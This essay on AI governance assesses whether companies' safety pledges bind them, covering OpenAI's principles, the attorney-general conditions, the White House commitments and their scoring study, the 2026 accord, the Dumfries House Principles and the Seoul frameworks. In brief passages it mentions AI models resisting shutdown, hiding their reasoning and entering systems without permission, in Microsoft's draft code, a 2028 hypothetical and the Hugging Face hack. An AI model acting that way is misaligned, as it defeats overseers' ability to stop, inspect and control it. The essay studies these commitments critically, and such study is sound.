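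Most of the verbs describe beliefs, wishes or needs, such as "we want", "we believe" and "we need to ensure". "We will" appears six times. One introduces an admission that OpenAI will get some things wrong, and another a promise to learn quickly. The other four are promises to resist the concentration of power, to work with others on new risks, to make "significant use" of the OpenAI Foundation's resources, and to be transparent about changes. The first three fail the test of a required act. It's hard to imagine, for example, what OpenAI could do that would prove it had not resisted the concentration of power.

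One sentence under empowerment comes closer to a rule. Altman writes that minimising harm will mean "erring on the side of caution" when evidence is short and relaxing constraints as evidence arrives. This at least puts the burden of proof on those who want to lift restrictions. He doesn't say how much evidence is enough, or who must see it.

The closest equivalent to the Charter's promise about racing appears under resilience. Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects, so that serious problems are "sufficiently solved" before OpenAI proceeds. This is a forecast, not a promise to pause, so OpenAI could recognize such a period and continue without breaking its word. The sentence improves on the Charter by including governments and covering problems that no single careful rival could solve, but it omits the Charter's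 number, its trigger and the word "commit".

### Whether the Charter still applies

Desmarais compared the two texts for Euronews in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Six months before Altman's post, OpenAI had agreed with two state governments to keep publishing and using the Charter. The post does not withdraw the Charter or even mention it. About two months after the post, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, and its opening line still referred to "the principles we use".

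The Charter is still published and has not been repealed, but OpenAI's newer list of principles omits the Charter's most demanding clause. If the 2026 principles replaced the Charter, OpenAI made the largest change to its principles in eight years without explaining what it had dropped, even though its one firm promise in the same post was to explain such changes. If both texts apply, nothing has been dropped, but an employee who wants to know what OpenAI would do about a careful rival on the brink of AGI will find an answer only in the older one. OpenAI could resolve this with a single sentence stating whether the Charter still applies.

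Altman defends OpenAI's adaptability by arguing that nobody can meet a very unpredictable future without being ready to change position. His example is OpenAI's hesitation in 2019 to release the weights of GPT-2, the numbers that make up the model, for fear of its effects on society. He now calls that worry misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems in steps and learning from each. He also says he can imagine trading some empowerment for more resilience. His argument deserves consideration, because a company tightly bound to its 2019 fears would have been worse at its job and possibly no safer.

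Critics read the same passage as a reservation of rights. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* argues that the list also justifies what OpenAI already does, because it presents the huge purchases of computing power that Altman admits "look weird" as necessary for universal prosperity. The article also doubts that democratic control of AI is compatible with the millions that AI laboratories spend on lobbying, and suggests that the post partly answered criticism of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* found that the focus had moved since 2018 from safety and long-term risk towards economic questions.

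Both readings fit the text, since a company can sincerely need room to change its mind and also find that room convenient. A flexible commitment differs from an empty one in its rule for revisions, and OpenAI's rule is thin. OpenAI says it will be transparent about changes, but it sets no notice period, doesn't promise to keep old versions available, and doesn't define an operating principle. The missing definition soon mattered. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* announced a "core belief" that gives the company reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The April principles contain no such limit, and without a definition, OpenAI decides whether a new core belief counts as a change of operating principle.

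### A fifth of an unknown quantity

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. Giving a figure is supposed to make a pledge less vague. Compute, meaning time on specialised chips, is the main limit on what such a team can try.

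Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team. OpenAI had by then disbanded it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that campaigners published in autumn 2026, lists the team as the first of four safety teams that the company dissolved in roughly two years.

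Altman replied to Leike's resignation by agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In August 2024 he wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as the pledge it had made in July 2023. But that pledge was specifically for controlling superintelligence, whereas the broader wording could include filtering abusive requests to ChatGPT. In OpenAI's favour, the original pledge committed the compute to a problem rather than a named team, so relevant work elsewhere in the company could count. The pledge's four-year period also runs until July 2027.

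Kahn's sources make it likely that the team received less than the 20% of compute OpenAI had pledged. Outsiders can't calculate the shortfall, because OpenAI never published how much compute it had secured or how much the team used.

Without a baseline, readers also could not tell how small a share of OpenAI's compute the pledge might become. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The pledge would then be 20 units over four years, or five a year. If OpenAI was using 500 units a year by the third year, it could keep the pledge with 1% of its compute. If the 2024 version meant 20% of whatever OpenAI was using at the time, it would require 100 units that year. The later promise may therefore be far larger than the earlier one, as well as much looser about what the compute is for.

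OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep its total compute secret, since rivals could learn from it. But it could have let an auditor see both the total and the amount allocated under the pledge, and published only the percentage. The pledge passed the tests for bound party and cost and had a deadline, but nobody outside the company could check whether OpenAI kept it.

### What the attorneys general secured

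The promises that gained legal force did so because OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its reorganisation. It wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Both attorneys general could object because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and holds charitable assets in California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. After pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 it accepted a list of conditions in return for their not objecting.

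The terms appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The most important ones concern who decides about safety. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings. The corporation must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.

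Measured by the later tests, this is a different sort of document from anything else OpenAI has published. A San Francisco court resolves disputes. Neither side can end the California agreement without the other's written consent. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the corporation
- a change to the corporation's mission
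- a loss of the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the corporation's directors, or another material cut in its special shareholder rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts to review any of the first four kinds of change at the nonprofit's expense. Although the state can't veto a change, notice gives it time to object or go to court, and Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general reserved the right to do so.

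California requires the corporation to publish the OpenAI Charter and describes it as containing the principles the corporation "will use", while Delaware lists actual use of those principles among the commitments it secured. So the promise to stop and assist now has some legal support, at least in Delaware, which it lacked for its first seven years. But the 21-day rule doesn't protect it, because that rule refers to changes to the corporation's "Delaware charter", which is its certificate of incorporation, a separate document from the OpenAI Charter. California's reference to the Charter "as published at" a web address could mean the October 2025 text or whatever OpenAI publishes there later. Delaware must receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but it is debatable whether an edit to the Charter would count.

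A promise can be legally binding and still be vague. A judge asked to enforce the stop-and-assist clause would still have to work out what "value-aligned" means. The California agreement adds another vague promise, that OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which a company could satisfy by doing very little. A committee with the power to halt a release would break no commitment if it never used that power.

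Critics' main doubt is whether the committee would use its power. Weissman, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI did not answer a request for details of how it would protect the nonprofit's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). A year later, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the corporation's board. The exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who was not on the corporation's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* correctly treats this appointment as the bare minimum, but OpenAI did meet a requirement that set a specific number and date. The review is less reliable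 when it claims that the California agreement requires proper staffing for the safety committee. The agreement obliges the corporation to supply staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires, but leaves it to the nonprofit to request them.

Much of the agreement depends on OpenAI's mission. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, followed its wording through the nonprofit's tax filings and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut it to one sentence that doesn't mention safety. Directors who must consider "only the mission" when they decide about safety therefore have only a sentence about benefiting all of humanity to guide them. That surely covers not harming people, but it leaves them to decide how much risk is worth taking for how much benefit.

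### Founding statements in court

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it in its early years, sued, claiming that its turn to profit breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched its leaders. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations had no conditions attached and that the restructuring was necessary to compete.

After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims. It answered only the first question on the verdict form, whether he had sued in time, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury found that he had missed a three-year limit, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's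 *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

The verdict therefore does not settle whether a laboratory's founding statements bind it, though not everyone can still bring that question to court. A time limit is a particular problem for promises of this kind because companies tend to move away from their founding purposes gradually, and a donor who waits to be sure may wait too long. The attorneys general don't depend on the argument that founding statements are binding. They have a signed list of conditions, and a breach next year would be a new breach.

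### Rules for the model, duties for the company

Microsoft took a different approach in September 2026, when it opened a public consultation on a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for MAI models, which it builds itself. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control").

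These rules are far more definite than a promise to resist the concentration of power. Testers can order a model to shut down and see whether it does. Hidden reasoning is harder to detect because testers need an independent way to know what the model was computing, but it still concerns what happens inside a machine rather than a company's attitude.

However, the rules address a piece of software, which can't make a promise or pay a fine. If a Microsoft model resists shutdown in 2028, the model has violated the code, but whether Microsoft has broken its word depends on what the company separately promised. It might have promised only to train towards the code, which would make the code a design goal that Microsoft could miss every year without breaking its word. The code would become a commitment if Microsoft made the firmer promise to test each model for resistance to shutdown before release,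 publish the results and withhold any model that fails.

Microsoft labelled the text a draft and asked for comments, so it has not yet bound itself to the text. THE Journal reported that the company was not yet using the draft in training, and Microsoft intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The consultation is also an easy opportunity to ask Microsoft to add, for each requirement it sets for the model, what the company will do if the model does not meet it.

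## Joint pledges from the White House commitments of 2023 to the Dumfries House Principles

A company that makes an expensive safety promise on its own may lose customers to rivals that promised nothing. A joint pledge can reduce that risk, because every company that signs takes on the same cost. But each company then needs a way to check that the others are doing their part. In 2023 the White House persuaded most of the leading American developers to endorse the same text, but it set up no way to check whether they followed it.

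### Eight commitments and thirty indicators

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in July 2023 to a three-page set of commitments negotiated by the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments.

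The companies worded some promises more firmly than others. They committed to set up bounties or prizes for people who report weaknesses in their systems, but only to "work toward" sharing information about dangers with each other and with governments. They also said they would help develop a framework for distinguishing AI-made audio and images from human-made ones, but only "as appropriate".

The pledges also had gaps in what they covered. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company whose models never surpassed those had no duties under it. In September the White House changed the threshold to the company's own best model, which brought in each signatory's next top model but still left out its smaller ones. The watermarking promise applied only to systems introduced after a company had developed a watermark,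 so the longer the company took to develop one, the more of its systems were exempt.

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, of Brown, Harvard and Stanford, examined what the companies had done in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and took the wording of each from the White House text. For each indicator and each of the 16 companies, two of the researchers independently looked for a company document showing that the company had done what it promised. They accepted only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analyses. Each company therefore controlled its own score by deciding what to publish, which the researchers considered fairer when comparing companies.

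The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the other 117. Random scoring would have produced agreement on about half, so the scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, or four indicators, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores also varied widely across the eight commitments.

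| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about dangers | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges and educate people about it | 3 | 35% |
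| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Keep model weights secure | 3 | 17% |

The 92% average is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models, and most of those received full marks for a commitment that did not apply to them. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

Model weight security matters a good deal because anyone who steals a model's weights has the model. The paper's abstract gives the average score on this commitment as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. The introduction lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which produces the 17% average, while the score table gives it 100%, which produces 22.9%. The researchers also write that no company earned full marks on this commitment,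 which favours the lower figure. Weight security comes last either way, and the choice changes the average across all commitments by less than one percentage point.

### Scoring the word "empower"

In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", meaning the staff who deal with abuse of a product. To score this, a researcher first has to decide what counts as empowering a team. A company could hire more people for it, give it a bigger budget, invite it to launch meetings or let it veto a release. Neither the White House nor the companies had chosen among these.

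Wang and colleagues required each company to explicitly identify a trust and safety team and to indicate in its documents that it gave the team adequate resources, authority to address potential risks, or both. They searched the company's publications for a passage that met both conditions, recorded the quotation and scored the company one or zero.

Only Google and Inflection passed, on the evidence that they had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 companies scored zero, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two highest overall scores.

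The rule is reasonable, but it is itself vague about what counts as "adequate" resources. It is also lenient in one respect, because a team with authority and three employees could pass. Perhaps no company would have passed if the rule had required a veto over launches, and more probably would have if it had required only a named team. The result of two out of 16 therefore depends heavily on a definition that the companies never agreed to, and any of the 14 that failed could reply that it had promised something else.

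This is hardly the researchers' fault, because anyone scoring a promise that names no specific action has to supply one. The companies could have avoided the problem by writing, for example, that the head of trust and safety may delay any launch by 14 days, and that the company will publish the number of delays each year.

The same commitment is hard to score when a company's actions both support and undermine it. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although its platforms' end-to-end encryption hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it. As of December 2024, OpenAI had the point for advancing safety research, although it had disbanded its Superalignment team seven months earlier. A yes-or-no indicator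 cannot record both kinds of conduct. Wang and colleagues question whether commitments this vague mean much.

### No public evidence is not proof of a breach

A zero means that the researchers found no company document good enough to show compliance. The company may have done nothing, acted without disclosing it, or published evidence on a page that the search missed. It may also have had no model within the commitment's scope, since the researchers scored each company's flagship model without first establishing whether the commitments covered it.

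Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish anything. They had a respectable reason not to publish details of their weight security, because these could help a thief. Companies may also lack permission to disclose what they have told a government. However, at least one company satisfied each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have published something without revealing much sensitive information.

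Only five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting their safety evaluations. The other 11 zeros are better evidence of broken promises than the 11 zeros on weight security, because here the companies promised to publish. If any of the 11 had released a model within scope and published no evaluations, it probably broke its promise, although the commitment exempts results that would be irresponsible to publish.

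A score of one shows only that a company has described a practice, because the researchers did not visit offices or interview trust and safety teams. They did, however, require more than a company's claim that it had complied. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence of sharing beyond what the public could already read. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not receive the point because it had not specified that these covered its AI systems.

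The study also cannot show that the pledge changed the companies' behavior. All 16 companies had signed it, so there was no comparison group, and nobody had scored them before July 2023. Every company reported what its models could do, but sellers do that without a pledge. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. The first group's two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to what the White House wanted.

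The pledge might have helped through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that has published technical guidance partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. The Forum's six members averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. But its members are also among the richest and most closely watched developers, which would probably have raised their scores anyway.

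Better evidence would come from scoring signatories and similar non-signatories on the same indicators before and after the pledge. Suppose, hypothetically, that signatories' average score rose from 40% to 55% while non-signatories' rose from 30% to 45%. Both groups would have gained 15 percentage points, so the pledge would appear to have had no effect, even though signatories still scored higher.

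The researchers make three recommendations. Commitments should be precise about the goal and about what evidence would show that a company met it. They should be targeted, with duties that suit each company or its place in the supply chain, because it makes little sense to demand security for model weights from a company that largely doesn't develop models. They should also allow public verification, for instance through a report six months after signing on what each company did about each commitment and what it would not have done otherwise.

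All of this is realistic. In a 2024 White House pledge against sexual images made without consent, Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties to suit their platforms. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and the actions it has taken on each. The page saves outsiders much of the searching that the study required, though it does not prove that the actions were sufficient.

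### The "morally binding" accord of September 2026

The next White House pledge came from an administration that preferred self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, Trump met AI executives in the weeks after a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had drawn attention to what OpenAI's systems could do without permission. The meeting produced a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it himself, alongside six executives:

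- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia
- Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX

All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not this time.

The accord has four points. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the wording of the first and the opening of the second, and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe the others for the Associated Press. Each company undertakes to:

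1. "Implement robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. "Empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
3. Partner with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls are working.
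4. Set up a committee of its board of directors to evaluate the reports from the internal and external auditors.

The second half of this list is much more precise than the first. An outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor and whether its board has a committee, but nobody can say when controls become "robust". The second point also uses "empower", the same verb for which 14 of 16 companies could show no adequate public evidence under the 2023 commitments. The new version at least gives the team the job of making sure that the controls work, but the team also needs some power to act when they don't.

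On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If that report is right, staff had already noticed the problem but lacked the authority to make anyone fix it. A company could satisfy a loose reading of "empower" by giving such staff a new job title without that authority.

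The Dumfries House Principles are better targeted than the 2023 commitments, mainly because they have fewer signatories and most of them train the most advanced models. Nvidia is an exception, since its main business is chips, but it accepted the same four points. The fourth point is also harder to apply than it looks, because the companies have different structures. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, belongs to the board of its nonprofit, not its corporation. If "board" means the corporation's board, OpenAI has to create a new committee. If the nonprofit's board counts, OpenAI may have little to do. A committee that reads audit reports would be a bigger change for Meta, whose safety framework gives the board no power over deployment, though reading reports would not give the committee the power to stop a model from being deployed.

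### Audits, deadlines and sanctions

The promise of an outside auditor is the accord's biggest advance. In 2023 the companies promised to use independent experts when testing new models, but they did not promise to let anyone check their internal controls as a whole. The value of the new promise depends on who chooses and pays the auditor and what standard the controls must meet, which the reported wording leaves open. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets the standards for those audits, regulators can discipline the auditors, and investors see the auditor's opinion. An AI company's auditor who reports only to a board committee may well find serious faults that no outsider learns about.

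It would also undercut the purpose of a joint pledge if Google's auditor reported only to Google's board and Meta's only to Meta's, because neither company would learn whether the other was bearing the same burden. Tom's Hardware quotes the accord's statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is ethically sound, but it describes six separate promises, with no reported duty for the companies to show one another the results.

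The accounts by Rugaber and colleagues, Tom's Hardware and Duball mention no date by which a company must hire its auditor or form its committee. The accord may still set dates, since a short news report can leave out such a detail, but a reader who relied on this coverage could not tell when a company was late.

Duball reports that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He also planned to name an overseer within days, after consulting the industry. Asked about misuse of the models, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with it. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by companies.

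"Morally binding" is an honest description if people notice "morally", which implies that no court will enforce the accord, but many will notice only "binding". The headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also includes a stronger comparison, "It's almost like a constitution". A constitution normally establishes who may enforce it and how to amend it, which are the two things that voluntary accords between companies most often lack.

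### The case for the accord, and against it

The accord has defenders. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances regulation against the freedom innovation needs, and pointed out that innovation includes better safety methods. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

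A better argument than any of these is that voluntary practice can help prepare for legislation. Companies that have worked with auditors for two years will have learned which audits find problems, and legislators could then require those audits of everyone. The accord allows for this, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. But "may" commits nobody to support such a law, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

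OpenAI's conduct that week partly supports the defenders. The day before the signing, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Sam Altman said on television that pacing progress sometimes means not training a model at all. Delaying a product is expensive, so the halt shows that a developer will sometimes pay for caution even when no law requires it. However, OpenAI halted the rollout before it signed the accord, so little of that caution can be credited to the accord.

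The critics complained about wording and enforcement. Rugaber and colleagues report that some experts objected to vague, broad language, and that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously promised them. A promise to continue existing work has value if the company might otherwise have stopped, but it requires little new of the company. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" and cited the recent hacks. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

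Pascal's objection would apply to any voluntary pledge, however well written. The objection to the wording is easier to meet. Each company could name its auditor, publish the auditor's terms of reference and list the members of its board committee. Checking for these disclosures would also be the quickest way to follow the accord's implementation, since they take only a few lines and reveal nothing useful to a rival or a thief. A signatory that discloses none of them should be treated the same way as a zero in the study of the 2023 commitments.

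### Ten principles and no signatories

The Dumfries House Principles were published on 4 December 2026. In September, King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The guests included Jensen Huang and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts discussions of international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks with participants. The King held a reception at Buckingham Palace to mark its publication.

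Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten principles by their headings. The table splits each heading into its grammatical subject, its main verb and a paraphrase of the rest.

| Subject | Verb | The rest, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| AI | is | an engine that human progress needs |
| Prudence at the frontier | is | common sense |
| AI | must | serve people and the environment |
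| Power | carries, should not | responsibility, and go without accountability |
| Human accountability | must | remain where the stakes are highest |
| The principles | apply | to the physical world as well as the digital one |
| AI | should | have safety, honesty and transparency in its design |
| The benefits and burdens of AI | should | fall fairly on everyone |
| AI | can and should | create more fulfilling and dignified work |
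| AI | can and should | bring better education to young and disadvantaged people |

The first column contains no company, government or person. "Must" appears twice, more than in many corporate texts, but its subjects are AI and "human accountability". Like the models in Microsoft's code of conduct, neither can owe anybody a duty. Nobody can test whether AI in general serves the environment, either.

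Each principle also has "practical implications", which come closer to naming specific actions. According to Thesis9, which relies here on Politico's reporting, people affected by the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security should be able to appeal to a human if AI played a part. Children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation by AI. According to another passage, data centres may be unsustainable if their builders damage the environment or ignore local communities.

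The right of appeal is the best of these, because an outsider could check whether patients can get a human to reconsider an AI system's decision about their treatment. But that decision is usually made by a hospital rather than a developer such as Anthropic, using software that a third company may have built on Anthropic's model. Any of the three could say that another was responsible for the appeal. To create a duty, a drafter would have to assign it to one of them, for example by requiring developers to refuse to sell models for medical decisions to hospitals that offer no appeal.

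### Who has agreed to the Dumfries principles?

Press reports give different impressions of who endorsed the principles. Thesis9 calls them voluntary, but also says companies put their names to them and asks whether anyone will hold "the signatories" to the text. The headline of Faisal (2026), *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, suggests an agreement too, but the article reports that the principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) likewise found no confirmed signatories.

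*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) credits "participants from" Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies, along with people from government, universities, charities and philanthropy, with contributing to the principles' development. It does not say that any company signed or adopted them. D'Cruz (2026), writing for the host in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, thanks those who attended the summit and contributed. An employee's participation does not commit their company to the principles.

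George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, said in the announcement that "we welcome" the Dumfries House Principles. He added that it is up to the companies building AI to let safety determine how fast they go and to keep people in control. That statement gives developers a responsibility, which none of the principles' ten headings does. But it includes no action, date or measure, and OpenAI could welcome the principles without changing any of its products.

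So the principles create no new duties for any company, or for the governments and universities whose people took part. The confidential drafting also makes it harder to attribute any particular line to a particular company. The King acknowledged some disagreement, so a company that later ignores a principle could say it had argued against that one. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had many loopholes, but the 16 companies behind them signed by name.

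This does not make Ditchley guilty of safety washing, because it did not present the principles as a set of duties. Its announcement said openly that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". It offered values and limits against which people might judge their choices when AI raises new dilemmas, and its director, James Arroyo, called the principles "the beginning not the end of the AI story". The misleading impression that the principles are binding comes from words such as "rules" and "signatories" in the coverage. The charge of safety washing would fit a company that told customers or legislators it had "signed up to" the principles, as though this limited what it could do.

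Thesis9 makes the best case for the text's usefulness by arguing that campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote it at the companies later. If a company that welcomed the principles later built a system with no way to appeal to a human, critics could remind it of the royal event. That could embarrass the company, but less than if it had signed the principles, because it could truthfully answer that it had never promised to provide such an appeal.

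Some who welcomed the principles wanted more to follow. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers must put them into practice by deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring systems as they change, and preparing to intervene when things go wrong. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use his country's G20 presidency to seek international guardrails. That effort is separate from the principles and would need governments to agree.

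The Times nicknamed the principles the "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, the charter that King John granted to his rebellious barons in 1215. Magna Carta would do fairly well on several of the eight tests. It bound a named party, the king, and let 25 barons judge whether he had kept his word. If he failed to remedy a breach within 40 days, they could seize his castles and lands. But John persuaded the Pope to annul the charter about ten weeks later.

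## The Seoul commitments and xAI's numerical limits

Numbers can make a commitment less vague without making it strict. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published two numerical limits that its models were supposed to meet before release. It had promised to set such limits a year earlier, at a summit in Seoul. Both limits were easy to understand and hard to reinterpret, but they ruled out very little.

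### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the leading American developers, Mistral in France, Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to set out:

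- thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them
- how it chose those thresholds, with specific examples of intolerable situations
- how it would keep risks below them
- what it would do if a model reached one

Under the Seoul commitments, a company would, "in the extreme", "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Keeping that promise would be expensive. Companies also had to publish a framework by a deadline, and anyone could check whether they had done so.

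However, each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that sets them high enough promises almost nothing. It may define them by a model's abilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or other factors, and it judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. The commitments also use "as appropriate" four times, to qualify risk assessment during training, the use of outside evaluations, governments' input on thresholds and the sharing of confidential details.

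Companies also have some freedom to decide which models count, because the commitments cover only those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because it was "not a frontier model". This was a fair reading of "frontier", since OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests, but the same reading could exempt almost everything a company sells except its best model.

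The Seoul text contains two useful safeguards: it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and a company that changes its approach must publish its reasons.

### Who published a framework

By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. METR still listed the same six as missing in December 2025.

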